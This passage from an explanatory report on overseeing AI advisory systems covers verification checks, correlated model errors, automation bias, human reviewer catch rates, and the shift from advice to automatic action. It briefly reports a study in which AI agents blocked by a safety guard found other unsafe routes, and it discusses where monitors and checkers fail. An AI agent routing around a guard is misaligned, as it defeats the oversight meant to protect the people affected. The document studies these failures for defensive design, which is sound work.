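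| Second model | The question and often the first answer | Agreement or disagreement | Another model's time, and a review of each disagreement |

Some of these checks can run at the same time. The support chat has 14 seconds to spare, which is enough for a rule checker and perhaps a fast second model. The family doctor's system has time for all five checks.

**Repeated sampling**, which means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. It does little to correct a wrong fact the model has learned, since the model will probably repeat it every time. When Wind and colleagues tried this on selected models, asking each question up to 20 times, the average results changed by no more than one percentage point.

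A variation is to change a detail that should make no difference and compare the answers. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest doing this with race or gender. If a loan recommendation changes with the applicant's race, the system has a fault that plain repetition would miss, because the system would give the same biased answer each time.

**Retrieval** gives the model relevant documents to work from and gives the person something to check. How much it helps depends on the documents. Wind and colleagues compared several arrangements:

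| Material given to the model | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Passages from one search of a radiology reference site | 76.0% | 9.6% |
| A report from a multi-step search of the same site | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| A short explanation by a clinician who knew the answer | 94.1% | 2.6% |

No hospital could use the last arrangement, because it requires somebody to know the answer already. But it shows how much results could improve with better documents. Adding one distracting sentence to the clinician's explanation raised high-risk errors from 2.6% to 3.5%. Filling the model's input with as much retrieved text as it could hold increased the average response time from 18 to 27 seconds but left accuracy almost unchanged, at 74.0%.

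The multi-step search gave right answers more often than the single search, but it also gave dangerous answers slightly more often, so a hospital that compared only accuracy would pick the wrong one. The study used text questions and models that run on local computers, and the strongest commercial models may do better. Retrieval can also find the wrong document, or the model can cite a real passage that doesn't support its claim. A link to the source helps only if the person opens it and reads the passage.

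**Rule checkers and simulators** test a recommendation without relying on a language model's judgement. A rule checker can compare a drug with the patient's recorded allergies in milliseconds. A simulator can predict whether a reactor will overheat after a proposed change. Bloomfield and Rushby note that when a reliable tool can verify an output, it doesn't matter how the AI produced it. But a simulator may be unable to handle an unusual proposal, and a checker given an incomplete allergy list can pass a dangerous drug.

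*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes monitors that make a model redo or withhold an answer that breaks a rule. The simplest monitors check for forbidden words or patterns, others apply the rules of the field, and the most ambitious try to predict a violation before it happens.

Somebody has to turn the organisation's requirements into rules that a computer can apply. Language models are not yet dependable at this, and a mistranslated rule can run without an error while enforcing the wrong thing. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of specification, checking and enforcement. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

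The review also covers a study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions by AI agents that handled transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Those agents acted by themselves, but an advisory system that keeps trying until a draft passes could similarly end up with one that breaks no written rule and is still wrong. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to most of the field's main claims, including the one this study supports, because each rests on only one or two studies.

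Choosing the right rules is harder than enforcing them. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The faults were in the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the developers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. The paper similarly criticises "guaranteed safe AI", a proposal to verify an AI system's behaviour against a formal specification and a model of the world. The proposal gives no explicit attention to finding the hazards.

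**Withholding an answer** when confidence is low works only if wrong answers come with low confidence. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model gave the same answer to a repeated question. When the models had no reference material, their confidence averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. The models made high-risk errors on 12.0% of all questions, and made them with at least 80% confidence on 8.0% of all questions. A system that withheld every answer below 80% confidence would therefore still let through about two-thirds of the high-risk errors.

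With the report from the multi-step search, the share rises to more than three-quarters (8.0 of 10.3). Better-organised evidence seems to have made some wrong answers more consistent. A higher threshold would stop more errors but also withhold more correct answers, so an organisation has to set the threshold using its own cases.

### When two models make the same mistake

A second model from another developer may catch errors that running the first model again can't, because it was trained differently. Suppose each model is wrong in 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases.

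Now suppose that 30% of each model's errors are *common-cause errors*, which the two models make together because they share data, training or assumptions:

common-cause errors: 0.30 × 5% = 1.5%

other errors that coincide by chance: 3.5% × 3.5% ≈ 0.12%

both models wrong: about 1.6%

This is more than six times the figure for independent models. The second model now exposes about two-thirds of the first model's errors, compared with 95% if it were independent. If the question has only two possible answers, the models disagree in 6.8% of cases. The first model is right in half of those, so half of the reviewer's warnings are false alarms. When the models agree, their answer is wrong 1.7% of the time.

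Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation in the invented example is about 0.29. That is realistic, because Gorbett and colleagues found an average of 0.25 when they asked 15 open models to judge the same true and false claims. The correlation may be higher when one model judges another's own writing.

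They also used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. By one method, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If each model had an error rate of 5%, that difference would reduce shared errors from 2.0% to 1.5%. Lowering both error rates to 3% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce shared errors to 1.1%. In the actual measurements, pairs from different families accepted the same false claim slightly less often by one method (8.9% against 9.8%) and slightly more often by the other (8.9% against 8.4%). This supports the trustworthiness view, since a more accurate checker can help more than a more different one.

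Other studies have also found large overlaps in models' errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had chosen at random. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

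In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Wind and colleagues found that all three members of a panel gave the same wrong answer to about 6% of radiology questions. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17. Newer models have since replaced those 67, but adding more models from the same generation would not have solved the 17 problems.

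Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 on the main task, judging how one sentence relates to another. They were therefore equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, their answer matched the majority of 100 people 90.9% of the time, though some of the sentences were ambiguous. Independent judges of the same quality would almost never have agreed unanimously on an answer that differed from the majority's.

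With so much overlap, a majority vote may do worse than the best model alone:

| Task | Models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Relation between sentences, main set | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Relation between sentences, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |

The same thing happens with computer programs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 versions of a program, written separately by different people, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares programs from twelve language models. Voting among them brought less than half the improvement expected from independent failures, and no combination beat the best single model.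 *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also reports failures that cluster in a few kinds of bug, but found that voting made programs more reliable than the average single version. The two results are compatible because voting can improve on the average program without improving on the best one.

An advisory system can show the person where its models disagree instead of taking a vote, and the person may have evidence that the models didn't use. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, so the correct answer was nearly always available, even when the majority missed it. But a lawyer who has to choose among several confident answers needs time and some independent way to judge them.

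Gorbett and colleagues offer a low-effort way to find some of the errors two models share without knowing the right answers. Testers ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. The test misses cases where both accept the false claim and reject the true one, so the number of shared errors it finds is a minimum.

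They also trained a detector to find shared errors among answers that two models agreed on. When they gave it one shared error and one correct agreement of a familiar kind, it ranked the error as riskier 82% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets, this fell to about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. An organisation that buys such a detector would have to test it on its own cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby want checkers to be different from the systems they monitor and demonstrably more reliable. A second language model often meets neither condition. For the low oil pressure warning, a simple comparison with the oil temperature may be a better check than another large model that reads the same faulty pressure sensor.

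### Checking the action as well as the diagnosis

Most of these measurements show whether an answer is correct. An adviser can also diagnose a problem correctly and then recommend the wrong action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for testing this in industrial plants. The system under test turns its advice into a structured record of the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence and any checks it made. A program then puts the record through five gates, T0 to T4, followed by a ranking and an audit.

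Suppose a chemical reactor that produces heat is losing its cooling, and the system diagnoses this correctly. The examples in the table are invented.

| Tier | What it examines | How the advice could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Whether the record is complete and valid | It names a valve that the plant doesn't have |
| T1 | The evidence and the state of the plant | It relies on a flow reading that the plant has marked as suspect |
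| T2 | Understanding of the hazard | It overlooks how quickly the reactor could overheat |
| T3 | Authority and procedure | It skips a required safety step |
| T4 | Physical consequences | In simulation, the temperature passes the limit before the action takes effect |
| T5 | Usefulness compared with other acceptable actions | It interrupts production more than necessary |
| T6 | Traceability | A reviewer can't reconstruct the reasons for the verdict |

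A record that fails any gate from T0 to T4 gets no overall score. Records that pass get a weighted average of evidence (15%), hazard understanding (15%), authority and procedure (20%), physical consequences (30%) and usefulness (20%). Without the gates, advice that was perfect except for a complete failure on authority and procedure would still score 80%. The gates prevent a good explanation or an efficient plan from making up for a forbidden action. T6 doesn't affect whether a record passes.

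The same action can pass or fail depending on the system's authority. At level A0, the system may explain, recommend checks and suggest that someone more senior take over, but it may not give direct instructions for operating the plant. At A1, it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve. At A2, it has constrained autonomy and may propose actions within fixed limits. A sensible instruction to open a valve could therefore pass at A1 but fail at A0. The system's authority can shrink during an incident, for instance when the sensors become unreliable, but the system can't expand it because the situation is urgent.

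ADMITBench also accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as correct answers when the evidence is poor or the system lacks authority. In one test case, for a distillation column, the right response is to escalate. A system can therefore pass with an incomplete diagnosis if it recommends a suitable precaution, and can fail even if it names the exact fault.

Fixed rules and simulations decide the result at each of the five gates, so the same record always gets the same verdict. This also avoids relying on a second language model, which could share the first one's errors. But people write the rules, and if the engineers who describe the plant forget a hazard, advice that ignores it will pass. The August 2026 release covers one reactor and one distillation column, both described by the same project. Misra and colleagues have not yet published results for any model, so it is still unknown how often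 current systems combine a correct diagnosis with an unacceptable action in these plants.

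## How well people catch wrong recommendations

Errors that get past the machine checks reach a person, who catches some and misses others. An organisation can treat this reviewer as one more component with a measurable error rate. Suppose that a share e of the recommendations reaching the reviewer are wrong. The *catch rate*, c, is the share of these that the reviewer rejects or corrects, and f is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then:

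final error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Here e(1 − c) is the share of cases in which the reviewer accepts wrong advice, and (1 − e)f is the share in which the reviewer rejects good advice. If e is 5%, c is 60% and f is 1%, the final error is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 2.95%. The reviewer removes 3 percentage points of error by catching wrong advice and adds 0.95 by rejecting good advice.

Hurry may lower the catch rate. So may a system that errs so rarely that the reviewer stops expecting mistakes. These cases are invented:

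| Case | e | c | f | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 5% | 60% | 1% | 2.95% |
| Hurried review | 5% | 30% | 1% | 4.45% |
| Hardly any review | 5% | 10% | 1% | 5.45% |
| Better system, careful review | 1% | 60% | 1% | 1.39% |
| Better system, reviewer no longer expects errors | 1% | 30% | 1% | 1.69% |

In the last three cases, following the system blindly would have produced fewer errors. A reviewer improves on the system only if:

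c > (1 − e)f ÷ e

If 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong and the reviewer rejects 1% of the good ones, the reviewer has to catch more than 19% of the wrong ones to prevent more errors than they introduce. If only 1% of the recommendations are wrong, the reviewer has to catch more than 99% of them, which is unrealistic. But if the reviewer of this better system rejects only 0.1% of its good recommendations, catching 10% of the wrong ones is enough. As systems improve, it becomes more important that reviewers don't overrule them without a good reason.

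The formula counts all errors equally and assumes that rejecting good advice always leads to a wrong decision, but a doctor who doubts a correct diagnosis may only order another test. The careful reviewer of the better system prevents 0.6 errors per hundred cases and causes 0.99. The review is still worthwhile if following wrong advice does more than 1.65 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. A missed stroke, for example, does far more harm than an unnecessary scan.

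### Automation bias

Researchers distinguish two forms of automation bias. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a cockpit system attributes a low oil pressure reading to a faulty sensor and the pilots ignore a real leak. An error of omission is missing something the system didn't flag, as when software fails to mark a bleed on a head scan and the doctor looks no further. The formula covers both if a missing alert counts as advice to do nothing.

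The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran the founding experiments in the 1990s. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes one with 80 students at a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and had to press the right button at each of 100 events. Half of them had a computer aid that announced the events and recommended a response to each. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

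The aid stayed silent at six events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. At six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these six instructions, or 65%, so they caught only about 35% of them, although the evidence they needed was on the same screen.

The aid still helped on average. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it, because it gave correct prompts at the remaining 88 events. An organisation that measured only the average would have judged the aid a success and missed the danger. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%, so telling people that a system makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it.

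Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, repeated the test with airline pilots in a simulator. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire. Afterwards the pilots said the message alone would not justify a shutdown. Some remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared, so a reviewer's own account of a check is poor evidence that it happened.

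Experience helps people catch wrong recommendations, but they still miss some. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, found complacency in both beginners and experts, mostly when they had other tasks to attend to, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice cut the share of correct ratings from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

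People also ignore good advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew the AI was right 85% of the time. When they had reason to worry about how they looked to others, they followed it 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.2%. The answers they gave in place of the AI's were right only about a quarter of the time. A reviewer who wants to look independent can therefore raise f without raising c.

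Zhang (2025) acknowledges in a doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, that measuring over-reliance by results has a drawback, because someone who follows a highly reliable system on the one day it fails may have made a reasonable choice. This matters when an organisation judges an employee, but less when it estimates how many errors will reach patients or customers.

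### Reviewing advice from language models

Recent experiments have tested fluent written answers instead of the flight simulator's prompts. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification. GPT-4o is an old model, but its age hardly matters here because the researchers controlled its mistakes.

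In the first experiment, people working without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, they solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%. Participants consulted it on about half of the puzzles. The table shows how often they then rejected its answer.

| Condition | Wrong answers rejected (c) | Right answers rejected (f) |
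|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no time limit | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds per puzzle | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Third experiment, reward and immediate feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% |

Even with the best of these rates, a reviewer would turn a system error rate of 5% into a final error rate of about 10%, mostly by rejecting good advice. That overstates the danger in a real workplace, because this chatbot was wrong half the time, which gave people some reason to reject its advice. The low catch rates are harder to explain, because people accepted most of the chatbot's errors even though its error rate should have made them suspicious.

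Shaw and Nave found that time pressure made people less accurate, but they found no reliable sign that it made people worse at telling good advice from bad. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts gave up a correct first judgment for wrong AI advice in about 7% of 560 assessments, with or without time pressure, although the errors seemed to be larger under pressure. Participants in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) took longer over decisions when the stakes were higher, yet tended to follow wrong advice more often, so extra time doesn't by itself help people catch more wrong advice.

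A reviewer who is unsure should often hold the decision or ask somebody else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that tested whether AI advice discourages this. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong.

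In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Even when each right answer earned ten cents and each wrong one lost ten, people with AI got 17% right, compared with 33% for people without it. When the advice appeared unrequested, as it does in most advisory systems, 1% of people declined to answer, compared with 35% of those who saw no advice. The questions were deliberately obscure, so the experiments don't show how often advice misleads people in ordinary work. But they suggest that people will rarely use an "I don't know" button once they can see an answer.

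How often people catch a wrong recommendation also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had actually written the suggestions and planted the errors. Reviewers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of errors that could be spotted only by understanding the reporting rules. Only 21% accepted one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction.

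A single average catch rate can therefore mislead. A support agent may reliably notice a misspelt name in a draft and still miss that the refund policy doesn't cover the order. The exact percentages depend on the ten tables that everyone in this experiment saw, but the gap between copying errors and errors of understanding is large. More than half of the suggestions counted in the results were wrong, a far higher share than in most working systems.

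People may catch an even smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI tools of different quality. Recruiters with the better tool read the CVs less carefully and performed worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. In a thesis, Zhang also found that people relied too heavily on AI after using it repeatedly. By contrast, Beck and colleagues found that it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, possibly because three examples are too few to change a habit.

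### When two are worse than one

Judging whether a reviewer helps requires comparing the person and the AI together with each of them alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) did this for 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.5 means one group did better by half the typical spread between results.

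People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses came from tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). For tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19) but too uncertain to rule out no effect.

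The result depended most on who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
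| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong in 27% of cases in both the bird task and the hotel-review task. With the birds, people reduced the error to 10%, so they must have caught at least 17 of every 27 mistakes, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, the error rose to 31%, so people must have changed at least 4 of every 73 right answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected some mistakes. You therefore can't predict from the AI's accuracy alone whether a reviewer will help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

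In more than 95% of the systems in this analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis is directly relevant to advisory systems. But most of the systems did not use language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also points out that the overall loss was no longer clear when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since tested whether the pattern holds for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find, read and summarise experiments, producing 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with their earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this loss to −0.20.

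The comparison with the better of the two rests on only 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. The agents may also have made mistakes. An auditing model from another developer checked a sample of 30 papers and agreed with 83% of the agents' decisions about which papers to include, but it found no wrong numbers in the data they had extracted. Still, the result is the same in two largely separate bodies of research, and the loss persists with newer AI.

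Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. This is only an association, but it fits the formula. A support agent who checks only whether the customer's story matches the order history, which the system may judge badly, has fewer chances to replace something correct with an error than an agent who rechecks the whole draft.

These results do not show that a hospital or an airline should remove the person whenever the AI scores higher. The experiments mostly measured average performance and did not weigh rare disasters more heavily. Somebody may also have to take legal responsibility for the decision.

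### Remedies and the time they take

**Explanations** give the reviewer reasons to judge, but they can also make wrong advice more convincing. A reviewer who couldn't have worked out the answer often can't judge the reasons for it either. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, and that they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Zhang's thesis similarly reports that explanations showing which features had influenced the AI reduced over-reliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones.

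In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants made decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning made them follow wrong suggestions more often, while highlighting parts of the text had no detectable effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared a bare prediction with three kinds of explanation. People distinguished right predictions from wrong ones best when they saw the prediction alone. The most persuasive explanations also made them much slower to respond, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared. AutoAnalysis, by contrast, found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, but it can't show that the explanations caused the gain.

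At a normal reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 100-word explanation takes 25 seconds to read. The support agent in the invented time budget has 35 seconds for the whole review, so reading a long explanation would leave too little time to check the order history.

**Confidence scores** are quick to read, but a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing them had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. People can't use the scores to catch errors that a model makes with high confidence, and the radiology models in Wind and colleagues' study often made such errors.

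**Asking for the person's own judgment first** prevents the advice from shaping it. Psychologists call such methods *cognitive forcing functions* because they make people think before accepting an answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but the person then has to do the work the system was supposed to save. In an experiment under time pressure described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, people who saw the AI's recommendation first answered faster than those who decided first, with similar accuracy.

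This remedy therefore suits the family doctor, who can write down three likely causes before opening the system's list. A support agent who had to write a full reply first would have no use for the system's draft, but could take a few seconds to decide whether the customer should get a refund before reading the draft. A less demanding version is to ask the person a pointed question about the advice. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts that sometimes contained errors. Prompts about the plan's assumptions improved the reviewers' accuracy, though not uniformly.

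**Enforced pauses** stop the reviewer from accepting advice at once. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested pausing only when users seemed to trust the software too much, and over-reliance fell. At a busy help desk, a ten-second pause on every draft would reduce an agent's capacity by about a fifth, compared with about 3% for a pause on one draft in ten. However, people may not use a pause to check the advice, as Tan and colleagues found with slow chatbots.

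**Showing evidence before a conclusion** lets the reviewer form a view first. Zhang's thesis, which includes a study of pilots choosing where to divert, recommends supporting people throughout a decision and introducing a recommendation only towards the end. A related idea is to present the case for each possible answer. *Confirmation bias* found that arguments for both sides helped people when the model's answer was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Two arguments also take about twice as long to read as one, and if the system is usually right, most of the extra reading is for cases that needed no correction.

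**Rewards and feedback** had the largest effect in Shaw and Nave's experiments, where together they raised the catch rate from 20% to 42%. The experiment can't separate their effects, but payment alone did less in other studies. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their reviewers, and it made no meaningful difference. Marcoccia and colleagues found a modest benefit from payment. Feedback may therefore account for much of the improvement. It takes a second to read, but someone has to know the right answer, which in real work often emerges weeks later or never.

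**Seeding known errors** solves that problem for a small share of cases. The organisation adds wrong recommendations to reviewers' normal work, records whether they catch them and then reveals the answer. Airport security similarly projects images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. Beck and colleagues' experiment shows that planted errors can reveal which kinds of mistake reviewers miss, but not whether planting them in everyday AI-assisted work makes people more careful. Good evidence on that is lacking.

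The cost in time is easy to estimate. If an agent reviews 100 drafts an hour and two of them are seeded, the test takes 70 seconds of that hour. The precision depends on n, the number of seeded errors:

margin of error ≈ 2 × √(c(1 − c) ÷ n)

If reviewers catch 60% of errors, a test with 20 seeded errors estimates that rate only to within 22 percentage points, which is almost useless. With 100 seeded errors, the margin falls to 10 points, but the test would take 50 hours of one agent's work. The organisation should also check some rejected recommendations to estimate f, because a reviewer who rejected everything would pass a test that contained only errors.

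Errors seeded to test reviewers have to resemble real ones. If they are all misspelt names, the test will overstate how often reviewers catch mistakes about policy. Seeding also makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers more alert than usual. The software has to block a seeded reply if the agent approves it, or the reply will mislead a real customer. *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, a one-page statement from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, recommends testing the person and the AI together, and seeding is one way to continue that test after the system is in use.

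The effort needed to reject a suggestion also affects how often people do it. Beck and colleagues required half of their reviewers to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These reviewers rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. But where missed errors do more harm than false alarms, rejecting a recommendation should take no more effort than accepting it. A help desk agent, for example, can flag a draft with one click and explain why later.

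### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need time free of other tasks. Complacency is worst when several tasks compete for attention, so a reviewer is more likely to catch a wrong diagnosis in five minutes set aside for it than in five minutes also spent answering the phone. Monotony is also a problem. The tutors Faas and colleagues followed disliked how repetitive it was to review an AI assistant's conversations, and found the work more stimulating once they could filter the conversations and choose what to focus on. Reviewers who approve a recommendation within seconds either had too little time or didn't use it, but those who take longer may not have checked it either.

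Reviewers need the skills to catch the errors that matter. Almost anyone can compare two numbers, but Beck and colleagues' reviewers mostly failed when they had to know the reporting rules. An organisation can have a program do the simple checks and leave the rest to a specialist. It should also test how well the reviewer does without the AI. If the reviewer does much worse alone than the system does, having them approve all its answers will probably add errors, and a narrower task may suit them better.

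Independent evidence lets a skilled person disagree for a good reason. Skitka's students had perfectly reliable gauges and still followed the aid two times out of three, so the evidence has to be where the reviewer will look. The display for the low oil pressure warning could show oil temperature and quantity beside the suggested fault, and an agent handling a refund could see the payment record before the draft.

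The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, including the right to say "I don't know" and pass the case on. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. Reviewers can lack that power even when the screen has a reject button. If a help desk pays its agents by the number of chats they close, an agent loses money by stopping to question a draft and may never hear about a wrong refund they approved.

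## Where advice turns into action, and how oversight changes

If a help desk pays agents for each chat they close, they may end up approving every refund the software suggests. The software is still advisory, since an agent has to approve each refund, but in practice its output determines who gets one. An organisation can gradually move from careful review to something close to automation this way, without anyone changing the software or the rules.

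The table uses a refund to show four steps from advice to action.

| Step | The refund | What can still stop an error | How fast it must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed advice | An agent checks the order history, then approves | The agent, after any machine checks | Before the decision deadline |
| Advice that people nearly always accept | An agent approves on sight | Machine checks beforehand, audits and complaints afterwards | Before the click, or while the company can still correct the mistake |
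| Action with a veto | The software pays after ten minutes unless an agent blocks it | An agent who notices, or a built-in limit | Within the ten minutes |
| Action without a veto | The software pays at once | A built-in limit or a separate guard, and later repair | Before the payment leaves, usually in milliseconds |

A company's records can look much the same whether employees check an AI's advice or approve it without looking. If 1% of the refunds the AI suggests are wrong, a perfect reviewer accepts 99% of the suggestions and someone who never looks accepts 100%. A manager who sees only the acceptance rate can hardly tell them apart, even though the first catches every error and the second catches none.

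A veto has a time budget of its own:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm is permanent

Suppose 60 refunds enter the ten-minute window together and an agent needs 35 seconds to check each one. The agent checks 17 in that time, and the other 43 go out unchecked.

Without a veto, safeguards can stop in advance only the errors that somebody foresaw. A limit of 1,000 euros a day on refunds caps the daily loss from wrong refunds, but it doesn't make any single refund more likely to be right.

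Some functions exist both as advice and as automatic action, which makes it possible to compare the two.

### Collision avoidance

Airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and calculates whether any is on a dangerous path. It uses rules that engineers wrote, not machine learning. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a first alert usually comes 20 to 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, so that the crew can look for the other aircraft and prepare. A *resolution advisory*, such as an instruction to climb or descend, usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before that point. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions.

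Pilots should start to respond within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the system reverses or strengthens an earlier instruction. The reason is simple arithmetic. For an aircraft in level flight that has to climb:

height gained = v × (T − d) − v² ÷ 2a

In this formula, v is the climb rate, T the warning time, d the pilot's delay and a the acceleration. For a climb of 1,500 feet a minute, v is 25 feet a second. EUROCONTROL recommends an acceleration of a quarter of a *g*, so a is about 8 feet per second squared. With 15 seconds' warning, a pilot who responds after 5 seconds climbs about 210 feet, while one who spends another 5 seconds checking climbs about 85 feet.

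The rules therefore leave pilots almost no room to review a TCAS advisory. They must follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre against it. Stall, wind shear and terrain warnings take priority over the advisory, but a controller's instructions do not. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) similarly requires pilots to obey at once, even against a controller's instruction. TCAS is advisory in that a pilot moves the controls, but the pilot's job is to carry out the advice.

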